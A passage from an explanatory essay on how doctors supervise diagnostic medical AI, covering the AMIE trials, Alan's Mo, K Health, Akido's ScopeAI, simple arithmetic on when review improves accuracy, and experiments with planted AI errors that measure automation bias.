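The same effect can help doctors when the roles are reversed. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote their own treatment plans and then revised them after reading an AI's recommendations. Their adherence to clinical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, and very few of their changes did harm. They didn't accept every recommendation; one physician rejected the AI's advice to start a patient on levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before a test had confirmed the diagnosis. The doctors had much to gain from the AI's suggestions because their own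 drafts were weaker.

The overseers had no training for this task, and the cockpit gave them too few options. These problems may have lowered the quality of all the reviews, but they don't readily explain why the AI's diagnoses fared worse. The same overseers worked under the same conditions when they reviewed the human clinicians' drafts, which they tended to improve.

The length of the AI's notes might have affected how raters judged the overseers' edits. Overseers often shortened the notes, for example by deleting the paragraphs in which the AI justified its differential diagnosis. A busy doctor may consider that an improvement, but a rater comparing the note with an answer key may notice only that useful information is missing.

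Vedadi and colleagues suspect that overseers and raters used different standards more generally. The scenarios did not specify a clinic, so each doctor had to imagine who would read the note and which tests were available. The researchers also cite earlier work in emergency departments, where people rating medical notes agreed much less once scribes (assistants who write notes for doctors) were involved. Old habits of judging notes, such as preferring short ones, may not suit notes written by an AI.

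Random disagreement alone would not produce this pattern, because it should raise about as many ratings as it lowers. A consistent difference in taste could produce it, and the trial can't rule that out because it had only one rater per case. A repeat with several raters per case would be an easy way to find out.

Finally, some of the most useful edits may not have affected the ratings. Zhang's reviewer told her to go to a hospital if the vomiting returned. This advice might have saved her life, but it would not have raised the score of her differential diagnosis. Overseers often added such warnings and more urgent referrals. The raters' assessments suggest that these were needed, since all three groups missed several cases that required escalation but rarely escalated without reason.

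Research on sleep recordings offers some support for this explanation, because it suggests that the apparent value of a review can depend on the measure used. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested people who used an AI to find arousals, brief disturbances in a patient's sleep. The teams typically did no better than the AI alone at marking individual arousals. But teams that used a transparent AI as a quality-control step often beat the AI alone on the total counts, which matter more to the doctor.

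This is the best defense of the overseers in the AMIE trial. It explains why the ratings might miss a benefit, but it doesn't explain why the diagnoses got worse. Shorter notes and fewer diagnostic edits might have kept the safety warnings without making the diagnoses worse.

### When review improves accuracy

Some simple arithmetic shows how good a reviewer has to be. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right on its own. Let *c* be the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *h* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. After review, the share of correct answers is

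*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

The first part is the correct answers that survive the review, and the second is the errors that the reviewer puts right. Review improves on the AI alone only if this total is greater than *a*, which simplifies to

(1 − *a*)*c* > *ah*.

In other words, the reviewer has to fix more answers than he or she spoils. What makes this difficult is that a good AI gives the reviewer few errors to fix and many correct answers to spoil. Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors, so *c* is 50%:

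| AI accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Correct answers at risk | *h* must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 800 | 12.5% |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 950 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 990 | 0.5% |

If an AI is right 80% of the time, the reviewer can change almost one in eight of its correct answers to wrong ones without lowering overall accuracy. If the AI is right 99% of the time, doing so for one in 200 cancels the benefit of review. Even if the reviewer caught every error, wrongly changing about 1% of the correct answers would cancel it.

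A reviewer can't choose *c* and *h* separately. Someone who approves everything scores zero on both and leaves the accuracy unchanged. Someone who always substitutes their own diagnosis brings the final accuracy to their own level, however good the AI was. A doctor who is less accurate than the AI can therefore improve the result only by stepping in where the AI is likely to be wrong and otherwise leaving the draft alone. This is a different skill from diagnosis, and it isn't clear that medical training teaches it.

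The trial allows a rough estimate of *c*. Raters gave an overall score of "fair" when the process contained a clinically significant error that the overseer corrected. Based on the published percentages, about 7 of the AI's cases were fair and 12 were poor or worse, so overseers corrected the serious errors in roughly 7 of 19 cases, or 37%. The same figure is 46% for the early-career physicians' cases and 56% for the NP/PA group's. I calculated these rates from small numbers of cases, and some of the errors may have been the overseers' own. Still, the AI's mistakes seem to have been harder to correct, perhaps because few easy ones remained.

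If the AI is right 82% of the time and a reviewer corrects 37% of its errors, review lowers overall accuracy once the reviewer spoils more than about 8% of the AI's correct answers. The edits lowered the rating of the AI's differential in 21.7% of scenarios. That figure isn't directly comparable, because a lower rating can leave the main diagnosis intact, but it is far enough above 8% to be some cause for concern.

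Other research suggests that the difficulty goes beyond one trial or one review screen. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Most of those people were not reviewing finished medical notes, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

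One reason may be that people hold on to their first answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time, and found that people were unlikely to change their minds when it correctly disagreed with them. Results were better when one person and the AI answered independently and a second person chose between their answers if they disagreed. The second person tended to side with the AI when it was right. They also endorsed some of its mistakes, but the AI was right so often that the gains outweighed these errors.

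Doctors still have something to contribute. In a randomized study of clinical consultations, *First, do NOHARM* (2025) found that physicians using an AI assistant scored lower than leading models alone, partly because they left out good recommendations that the assistant had made. If they had added all of those recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did, and higher than the assistant, because they knew things that the AI had missed.

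Adding to a plan is also safer than deleting from it, at least for accuracy, because an overseer who only added missing warnings and tests would rarely spoil a correct diagnosis. But this would lead to longer plans and more testing, which can also harm patients.

### Rare errors and serious harm

The condition above treats all mistakes as equal, which no doctor would do. Missing a heart attack is far worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test. To allow for this, let *L* be the average harm that the reviewer prevents by correcting an error, and *S* the average harm from spoiling a correct answer. Review then reduces total harm if

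(1 − *a*)*cL* > *ahS*.

Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but changes 2% of its correct answers to wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 5 errors and introduces about 20. The review still reduces total harm if the average corrected error is more than about four times as harmful as the average introduced error. That is plausible in medicine, where the corrected errors might include missed heart attacks and internal bleeding, while the introduced errors might mostly lead to extra tests.

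A reviewer could just as easily correct five trivial errors and, in one of the 20 spoiled cases, cancel an urgent endoscopy that the patient needed. The important measure is how many of the *serious* errors the reviewer catches, and an overall catch rate can hide this. If only 2 of the AI's 10 errors are dangerous, a reviewer who corrects 5 could catch both or neither, so the risk of rare, grave errors justifies review only if reviewers find them.

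Lijo also accounts for the reviewer's time. In this model, checking stops being worthwhile once the AI's error rate falls below a threshold that depends on how serious a missed error would be. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if missed. Checking is then worthwhile as long as the AI is wrong in more than about 0.85% of cases. If a missed error wastes ten times as much time, the threshold falls to about 0.08%, so even an AI that was right 99.9% of the time would be worth checking.

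Lijo's model assumes that checking never damages a correct draft. The AMIE trial gives good reason to doubt this, so the model overestimates the benefit of review. A simple count of right and wrong answers underestimates that benefit when the errors are dangerous. To judge the value of review, a hospital would need to know how often the AI makes serious errors, how often reviewers catch them, and how much harm unnecessary changes do.

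The AMIE trial is much too small to supply those figures. An AI that made no dangerous errors in 60 cases could still make them in almost 5% of cases overall, using the usual 95% confidence limit. By the same calculation, showing that the rate was below Lijo's threshold of 0.85% would take 352 checked drafts with no such errors, and showing that it was below the lower threshold of 0.08% would take about 3,600.

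## Physician supervision with real patients

The patients in the guardrailed AMIE trial were actors, so a bad answer could not hurt anybody. Between April and November 2025, Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tried a newer version of AMIE on people who needed care. In this study, reported in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients typed their symptoms to the AI while a doctor watched.

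This version could tell patients what might be wrong with them, so the researchers relied on the supervising doctor, instead of a guardrail, to step in if that went badly.

### A doctor on the call

The patients had booked urgent care visits at a large primary care practice for problems that triage staff did not consider emergencies. The study excluded pregnant patients, people whose main complaint was a mental health problem, and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit.

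AMIE took a history, summarized it and asked for corrections, much as the guardrailed version did. It then named possible diagnoses and, if the patient asked, suggested next steps to discuss with their clinician. It called these tentative and added disclaimers.

Meanwhile a board-certified internist, whom the researchers call the AI supervisor, watched the patient's screen over a video call with the camera off. Seven internists shared this work. Their training told them to stop the chat in any of four situations:

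- The patient seemed at immediate risk of harming themselves or someone else.
- The conversation with the AI was causing the patient significant distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

As soon as the chat ended, the supervisor debriefed the patient to address their concerns and correct anything the AI had got wrong. A different clinician then saw the patient at the booked visit. The researchers sent that clinician the transcript and a summary, including the list of possible diagnoses. AMIE also wrote a management plan, but the researchers kept it for later analysis and did not show it to the patient or the clinician.

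At Beth Israel, the supervisor could interrupt or correct the AI, and the treating clinician questioned and examined the patient and made the decisions. Nobody had the overseeing physician's job of approving an AI's draft. The study is therefore a better test of whether AMIE can talk to patients safely than of whether a doctor can fix its medical advice.

### No stops and three remarks

The supervisors didn't stop any of the chats, but they spoke up three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's claim that the patient's operation was still to come, when it had already taken place.

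Two of these remarks were about emergencies, where the overseers in the guardrailed AMIE trial had also found something to add. The three remarks are probably a better guide to how often AMIE needed help than the zero stops, because a supervisor who can correct a problem a few minutes later has little reason to interrupt.

Zero stops in 100 chats also does not show that the true rate is zero. Suppose every chat has the same chance *p* of needing a stop, independently of the others. One chat then passes without a stop with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* chats in a row do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

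(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 100 chats this gives 2.95%. There is also a shortcut. Taking logarithms turns the equation into *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and the right-hand side is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It means the Beth Israel result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The practice had 1,452 urgent care visits on its schedule during the study, and 3% of those would be about 44 stops.

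Even the 3% limit is generous to AMIE, because it combines chats run on two different models. The first 50 or so used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which became slow on the study's equipment, so the researchers switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, but 50 clean chats with one model can only support a limit of about 6% for that model.

The calculation also counts stops, and a dangerous chat leads to a stop only if the supervisor recognizes the danger. If supervisors recognize a share *d* of the dangerous chats, the limit on the rate of dangerous chats becomes 3/(*nd*). If they recognized half, the limit would double.

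The study did not measure *d*, but three physicians later rated each conversation, and none of them rated a chat they had supervised. Their median rating of how well AMIE looked after the patient's welfare was good in 97 of 98 cases and neutral in the other. The supervisors are therefore unlikely to have missed many serious problems.

The same physicians rated AMIE's management plans, which nobody had used. They gave 2 of the 98 plans an unfavorable score for safety, compared with none of the treating clinicians' plans. The difference is far from statistically significant. But a doctor who had to approve AMIE's advice would have needed to catch plans like those two, and the zero stops are not evidence of whether the doctor would have caught them.

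The patients were also easier to keep safe than the general public. None needed to go to an emergency department, so the study could not show whether AMIE would send someone there in time. They knew a doctor was watching, which may have discouraged them from arguing with the AI or testing it. Screening also missed two people whose bookings gave a different reason but who, after starting a chat, turned out to want help with a pregnancy-related or mental health problem. A clinic that planned to exclude such patients would have to expect some to reach the AI anyway.

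### Accuracy with real patients

Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 90% of the 98 cases where the patient attended the visit. The diagnosis was among the first three on AMIE's list in 75% of cases and first in 56%.

AMIE's top-1 accuracy in the trial with actors was much higher, at 81.7%. The two figures come from different versions of the system and different kinds of cases. An actor's script is written around a diagnosis and contains the clues needed to reach it, while a real patient with a sore back may get better before anyone finds the cause. AMIE also could not examine the real patients or see their records.

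In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the researchers scored AMIE against a clinician's judgment. That clinician had usually been sent AMIE's list before the visit. If the list influenced the clinician, AMIE was scored partly against its own output. Its accuracy did tend to be higher in these cases, though they may have been more straightforward. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that a diagnosis without testing is a weaker standard. AMIE's accuracy was still high in the 46 cases that a test confirmed.

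The researchers also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the treating clinicians. They put both into the same format and cut the lists of diagnoses to equal length, so that the raters could not easily tell which was which. The raters found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans significantly higher for practicality and cost-effectiveness.

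The study compared AMIE with doctors who had its help. The clinicians could use the patient's record, a physical examination and AMIE's transcript, yet their diagnoses were not clearly better than AMIE's. The study had no group of patients who went without the AI, so the results cannot show how much AMIE improved on usual care, as Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) point out in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*.

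Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE proposed less economical plans because it had less information and so had to keep more possibilities open. The clinicians also knew their own clinic, including which tests patients could easily get. Such local knowledge could remain a reason to involve a doctor even when the AI is the better diagnostician, unless developers can supply it to the AI.

AMIE estimated its own confidence throughout each conversation. This estimate rose whether or not AMIE was moving toward the right diagnosis, and it was no higher in the conversations where AMIE's first choice was correct. A clinic that tried to save time by sending doctors only the low-confidence cases would have gained little from this version's estimates.

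### Transcripts that clinicians had no chance to read

The treating clinician was supposed to read AMIE's material before the visit but did not always do so. The clinicians who saw the 98 patients returned 60 completed surveys, and in 16 of these the clinician reported having had no chance to review the transcript or summary.

It is unknown whether clinicians read the material before the 38 visits without a survey, so they may have read it before as few as 44 of the 98 visits (45%) or as many as 82 (84%).

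The causes seem to have been ordinary, and better software could fix most of them. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it to the clinician in time. When the patient was due to see a resident, only the resident received the transcript, although a senior physician had to oversee the final plan.

An unread transcript did little harm at Beth Israel because the clinician was going to question the patient anyway. Under asynchronous oversight, reading the transcript replaces the visit, so if the transcript went unread, no clinician would meaningfully check the AI's work.

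The clinicians who read the material found it helpful in 33 of 44 cases, and in 25 they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews, they said it let them spend the visit verifying the patient's history instead of collecting it. Some complained that it made them prepare for the same patient more than once.

Verifying is quicker, but a clinician who starts from a well-organized history may check what is there and not think to ask about what is missing. The interviews could not measure this risk.

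### What the supervisors said about the work

Five of the seven supervisors agreed to an interview. Much of what they described was technical support. Patients needed help logging in, sharing their screens and allowing microphone access before they could talk to AMIE.

Once the chat began, the supervisors mostly watched. They found AMIE thorough, generally agreed with its assessment of the case, and thought it was good at steering rambling patients back to the important details. Older patients took longer, partly because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to describe.

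They worried about situations that had not come up in the study. AMIE might misjudge an urgent case, or encourage an anxious patient's fears by taking every symptom seriously. It might also give a doctor a first impression that was hard to set aside. Overall, they compared it to a resident who works best under clear supervision.

Brodeur and colleagues call this form of supervision resource-intensive but do not say how many hours it took. If, hypothetically, each chat lasted 20 minutes and each debrief 5, supervising 100 patients would take a doctor nearly 42 hours, or about 14 hours for each of the three remarks. The patients would still need their ordinary visits.

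Having a doctor watch the whole conversation may be reasonable in a first trial, when nobody knows what the AI will do. It would be hard to justify in a permanent service, because the doctor might as well conduct the conversation.

### Mo: rating every reply

In the autumn of 2024, the French health insurer Alan tried a less demanding form of live supervision with its chat assistant, Mo. Alan's members could already text a general practitioner (GP) through an app. Alan offered some of them the choice of chatting with Mo instead of waiting for the doctor (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024, *Conversational Medical AI*).

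Mo's replies, including its medical advice, went straight to the patient. A GP had 15 minutes to rate each reply and could hide it, but a GP who hid a reply also took over the conversation. When Mo had finished, the GP had to read the whole exchange, assess it and write to the patient to confirm or add to the advice.

Many of these ratings probably came too late to influence the conversation. Mo sent 1,265 messages in about 300 completed chats, or roughly four per chat. It typically replied within seconds, and patients in about a minute. At that pace, an average chat would be over in five or six minutes. A GP who followed along could still intervene, but one who took the full 15 minutes allowed for rating the first message would be reviewing a finished conversation. The compulsory message at the end was therefore an important part of the safeguard.

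The GPs rated 95% of the messages positively and 45 as poor, and hid 3. They judged none of the 298 completed conversations dangerous overall, although one contained potentially dangerous inaccuracies. By the rule of three, zero in 298 is consistent with a true rate of dangerous conversations of up to about 1%.

These ratings came from the same doctors who supervised Mo, and nobody rated the doctors' own chats with patients in the same way. So the trial cannot show whether Mo made more or fewer mistakes than the GPs. It also covered only suitable cases, because Mo itself had set aside 41% of conversations as administrative or showing signs of mental distress.

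Lizée and colleagues did not measure how long supervision took. For each chat, a GP had to rate about four messages, read and assess the full conversation, and write a message. The GP did not have to think of the questions or wait for the answers, so supervision may have saved some time, but it is not obvious that it saved much.

### K Health: recommendations below the visible screen

At Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic in Los Angeles, an AI system gives its recommendations to a doctor, who then sees the patient by video. K Health built the system from medical rules and older kinds of machine learning. Before the visit, it asks the patient about 25 questions in five minutes. It then combines the answers with the patient's record to suggest diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals.

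Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied 461 visits from the summer of 2024. Experienced physicians rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating doctors' final decisions as optimal in 67.1%. They scored the AI higher in 20.8% of visits, the doctor higher in 11.3%, and the two equally in the rest.

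The AI was better at following guidelines, ordering the right tests and noticing certain warning signs, such as eye pain in someone who wore contact lenses. The doctors were better at avoiding sending patients to the emergency department unnecessarily. They could also look at the patient and respond when the patient's story changed between the questionnaire and the video call.

The doctors may not have seen the AI's recommendations, because they had to scroll down the page to reach them. Zeltzer and colleagues had no record of who scrolled, so they could not tell doctors who rejected good advice from doctors who never saw it.

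The raters considered about 21 of the doctors' decisions potentially harmful, and in about 12 of these visits they rated the AI's recommendation as optimal. A better screen might have prevented some of those decisions. The raters also considered about 13 of the AI's recommendations potentially harmful, and in about 8 of those visits they considered the doctor's decision potentially harmful too. The doctor and the AI may have missed the same thing, or the doctor may have followed the AI's bad advice. These numbers are weighted estimates from a small number of cases, so they are rough.

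The AI's overall lead also warrants caution. K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped rate the cases. The raters could tell which recommendations came from the AI. They read transcripts instead of watching the video, so they could not see everything that had influenced the doctor.

When the system was unsure whether a patient needed emergency care, it sensibly limited its role to suggesting that the doctor consider emergency care, and withheld all other recommendations. This happened in 133 of the 639 otherwise suitable visits with complete records, or about one in five. The 461 visits exclude these cases, so the AI was scored only on visits where it was more confident.

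The doctors' visits lasted 17.7 minutes on average, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether the AI made them shorter. The raters took about 20 minutes to read and score each case. A working doctor would be faster, because the raters had to judge two sets of decisions and fill in a research form. Still, a careful review can take as long as seeing the patient, so a clinic that expects review to save a lot of time should ask how careful the review will be.

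### Akido: approving another person's visit

Akido has claimed the largest saving in doctors' time. The company, formerly Akido Labs, runs clinics where a medical assistant conducts the visit using software called ScopeAI, and the doctor spends time only on the result. According to Web Summit's *Solving humanity’s healthcare crisis means turning to AI*, visits last 45 minutes and ScopeAI drafts a diagnosis and care plan, which a physician reviews and changes before any orders go through.

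According to Web Summit, Akido's doctors can each handle four times as many patients a day. If a doctor used to spend 20 minutes with each patient, that would leave 5 minutes for each review. Physicians in the guardrailed AMIE trial needed about 60% as long as a full consultation, which would be 12 minutes. Akido's doctors may be faster because an assistant has met the patient and can answer questions, but they may also be checking less.

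Akido has since grown and changed how it describes the product. *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ScopeAI now operates across 100 clinics and in virtual and street medicine services, which together cover about a million people. The announcement describes ScopeAI as a tool that listens during visits and gives physicians a head start on the diagnosis. It also credits ScopeAI with a 55% fall in emergency department use among homeless patients in Los Angeles.

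That would be an impressive result, but it is the company's own figure, and Pennic describes no comparison group. The announcement also leaves out how often doctors change ScopeAI's plans and how long they spend on them. Those numbers would be among the most useful in the field, because Akido has far more patients than any of the trials.

### Live and delayed review compared

| System | When the doctor looks | What the doctor sees | Physician time |
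|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE at Beth Israel | Throughout the chat | The patient's screen | The whole chat and a debrief, followed by another clinician's full visit |
| Mo | Within 15 minutes of each reply, and again at the end | Each reply, then the whole chat | About four ratings, one full review and one message per chat |
| K Health | Around and during the video visit | A summary of the intake, and the AI's recommendations if the doctor scrolls down | A full visit, 17.7 minutes on average |
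| ScopeAI, as Web Summit describes it | After the assistant has gathered the history | A draft care plan | About a quarter of the previous time per patient, if the fourfold claim is right |

Live supervision lets more mistakes reach patients than asynchronous oversight, in which the doctor can remove a mistake before the patient receives anything. A live supervisor can correct a mistake quickly but can't prevent the patient from seeing it. At Beth Israel, the supervisor read AMIE's replies on the patient's own screen, so the patient could read a bad answer as soon as the supervisor did. Mo's patients could read one up to 15 minutes before a doctor rated it.

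Live supervision lets a doctor act quickly when a patient is in danger. A supervisor watching Amy Zhang's conversation could have sent her to a hospital at once. A clinic could try to combine this speed with the benefits of delay by holding ordinary advice and alerting a doctor immediately to possible emergencies. That would take much less of doctors' time than watching every chat, but it would depend on the AI recognizing the emergency, which the Beth Israel study could not test.

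Larger studies with real people are now appearing. Brodeur and colleagues cite a randomized trial from January 2026 in which specialist consultations were more efficient when a chatbot interviewed patients first. In Google Research's *SymptomAI*, 13,917 participants described their symptoms to one of five experimental AI agents. A safety study of that size with no serious events would lower the rule-of-three limit to about 0.02%. But SymptomAI was designed to compare ways for an AI to conduct the interview, so it provides little evidence about how doctors should supervise the AI.

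Google's trial with Included Health is more relevant. Schaekermann and Chen describe it as comparing AI-managed interactions with standard clinical practice, which would provide the control group that the Beth Israel study lacked. If the researchers also record how long clinicians spend on each patient, the trial could produce the first reliable estimate of how much time this kind of supervision takes.

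## Do clinicians catch the AI's errors?

The supervisors at Beth Israel rarely stepped in, but nobody knew in advance how many errors there were to catch. To measure how many errors doctors catch, researchers need to know beforehand where the errors are, and the easiest way is to insert them deliberately.

In experiments of this kind, doctors have often missed a large share of the AI's errors. Other studies have looked at the opposite failure, in which doctors reject or ignore correct advice. The same doctor can make both mistakes, and a warning to be more skeptical of the AI may reduce the first while increasing the second.

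### What there is to check

A clinician checking an AI's draft may have to catch three kinds of error. The draft may state a false fact, such as that a patient has no abdominal pain when she told the AI that she did. It may lack important information because the AI never asked for it, as when the AI didn't ask Amy Zhang about black stools. Or its facts may all be true but its conclusion wrong, such as a diagnosis of reflux in a man whose chest pain is angina.

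A reviewer can find a false fact by comparing the note with the transcript. Nothing on the screen marks a question that was never asked, so the reviewer has to think of it. To judge the conclusion, the reviewer has to work through at least part of the case again.

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) draws a similar distinction for AI answers that cite medical research. A doctor can quickly confirm that a cited study exists and contains the claim. Checking that the AI has interpreted the study correctly takes much longer, because the doctor has to know the study's limitations and which patients it excluded. Deciding whether the overall conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient takes longer still, and by then the doctor has redone most of the work the AI was supposed to save.

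*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. Doctors may therefore be most trusting of the conclusions that are hardest to check.

Studies use the word "hallucination" for errors that take different skills to catch. For example, *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) tested whether 142 trainees in general practice could spot three types: a correct answer with a flawed explanation, a wrong answer with an explanation that contradicts the evidence, and a wrong answer with a correct explanation. Knowing the relevant facts would be enough to spot the explanation that contradicts the evidence, but to catch the wrong answer with a correct explanation, a trainee would also have to notice that the answer doesn't follow from the explanation.

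### Planted wrong diagnoses

A randomized trial from Pakistan, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, tested whether doctors notice a wrong diagnosis. According to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

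Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional diagnostic resources and a recommendation on each case from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, describes these errors as clinically significant.

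According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), doctors earned points for three plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their final choice and sensible next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

On the trial's main outcome, the full reasoning score, doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The trial's most quoted figures are for a secondary outcome, the accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis alone, which was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with some flawed advice. Ashoo gives 90% and 76% for the journal version.

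Both averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half of the flawed group's cases came with good advice. If the doctors matched the control group's 90.5% on those three cases, they would have to have been right only about 62% of the time on the three with planted errors to average roughly 76% overall. With the adjusted difference, the 62% would fall to about 54%.

NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors never saw the errors. If the other 30% matched the control group's accuracy, the doctors who read the bad advice got about half of the flawed cases right. This very rough estimate suggests that wrong recommendations misled these doctors on about four in ten of the cases they would otherwise have diagnosed correctly.

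The trial compared doctors given flawed advice with doctors given good advice and had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Other studies suggest this can happen. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice helped a great deal and incorrect advice pushed accuracy below its baseline. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 111 novice medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. They found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly raise it above that of students given no explanation.

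Ashoo also concludes from the Pakistani trial that AI training and standard medical resources made no difference to automation bias. The trial can't show this because every doctor in it had both. It does show that 20 hours of training did not prevent automation bias, though untrained doctors might have done worse.

### Experienced reviewers

An experiment with mammograms (X-rays of the breast) tested whether experience makes doctors less likely to follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and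 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was right would see little reason to pay for a senior reviewer.

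One experiment does support review by doctors. *How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions?* studied doctors using a decision support tool in a physical simulation of an intensive care unit, and concluded that doctors would stop most unsafe recommendations. The setting may have helped, because a doctor treating a simulated patient in a realistic room has more to compare the advice with than one reading a written case. Some unsafe treatments may also be easier to recognize than a plausible wrong diagnosis, because a doctor can know that a treatment is dangerous without knowing which treatment is best.

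If that's right, doctors may be better at vetoing dangerous plans than at improving ordinary ones. A health system could use them mainly to veto such plans, but a diagnosis that falsely reassures a patient can be just as dangerous and would look much less alarming.

### False facts

In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, junior clinicians were asked to find hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o during simulated patient encounters. According to Ashoo, they found only 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher.

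The 13% who missed all 12 hallucinations may have been unlucky rather than unusually careless. If every clinician had a 15.8% chance of spotting each hallucination, about 13% would miss all 12 by chance. Poor detection seems to have been normal across the whole group, so removing the worst reviewers would not have solved the problem.

The result on stakes is more worrying, because people usually defend imperfect reviewers by saying they will concentrate on what matters. To do that, a clinician has to recognize which statements are suspicious, and knowing that the patient is seriously ill doesn't help much if the false statement looks like the true ones.

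These clinicians did far worse than the overseers in the guardrailed AMIE trial, who consistently corrected confabulated details. The groups differed in experience, but the type of false claim probably mattered too. AMIE's overseers could check details against the transcript, while a clinician who reads a false claim about medicine must already know it is wrong or be suspicious enough to look it up. Drafts limited to what the patient said would be easier to check than drafts that also explain the research, but patients want to know what their symptoms mean.

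Doctors who write with an AI also leave factual errors in the text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed ten peer-reviewed studies of clinicians working with language models. The quality of documentation improved, but factual error rates remained at around 26% to 36%. The next doctor may take good writing as a sign of care, even when it contains mistakes.

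### Missing questions

None of these experiments properly tests whether a reviewer notices that the AI failed to ask something. A written case normally contains the facts needed to solve it, because otherwise graders couldn't mark the answers fairly. The doctor's job is to interpret those facts, whereas in real medicine much of the skill is noticing that a fact is missing.

Asynchronous oversight has a serious gap because reviewers can miss questions the AI failed to ask. Suppose the AI never asks a woman with a new headache whether she is pregnant. Its note could match the transcript and its diagnosis could fit everything she said, so a reviewer who checked both would find no mistake.

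Researchers could fairly easily test whether reviewers notice missing information. They could take complete interviews, delete one important question and its answer from some of them, and have the AI draft a note from each one. They could then count how often reviewers asked for the missing information, and how often they asked for something unnecessary when nothing was missing. The second count is needed because a reviewer could do well on the first by requesting a follow-up for everyone.

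### Good advice that doctors don't use

Concern about the opposite failure grew after *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported the trial described earlier, in which GPT-4 alone far outscored the doctors who could consult it. The obvious explanation was that the doctors had seen good advice and rejected it.

The trial is weaker evidence that doctors reject good advice than people often suppose. The doctors had no finished answer to approve, so they might have asked GPT-4 too little, asked badly, or failed to copy a useful point into their own answer. Doctors who never obtained good advice need a different remedy from those who rejected it.

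Later trials of doctors working with AI have mostly had better results. NEJM Clinician reports one in which 67 fully trained physicians and 25 residents worked through five complex cases based on real patients. The doctors with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with conventional resources alone. This trial tested management, including how to balance tests, treatments and risks. An AI may have more useful points to add there than in a search for one diagnosis.

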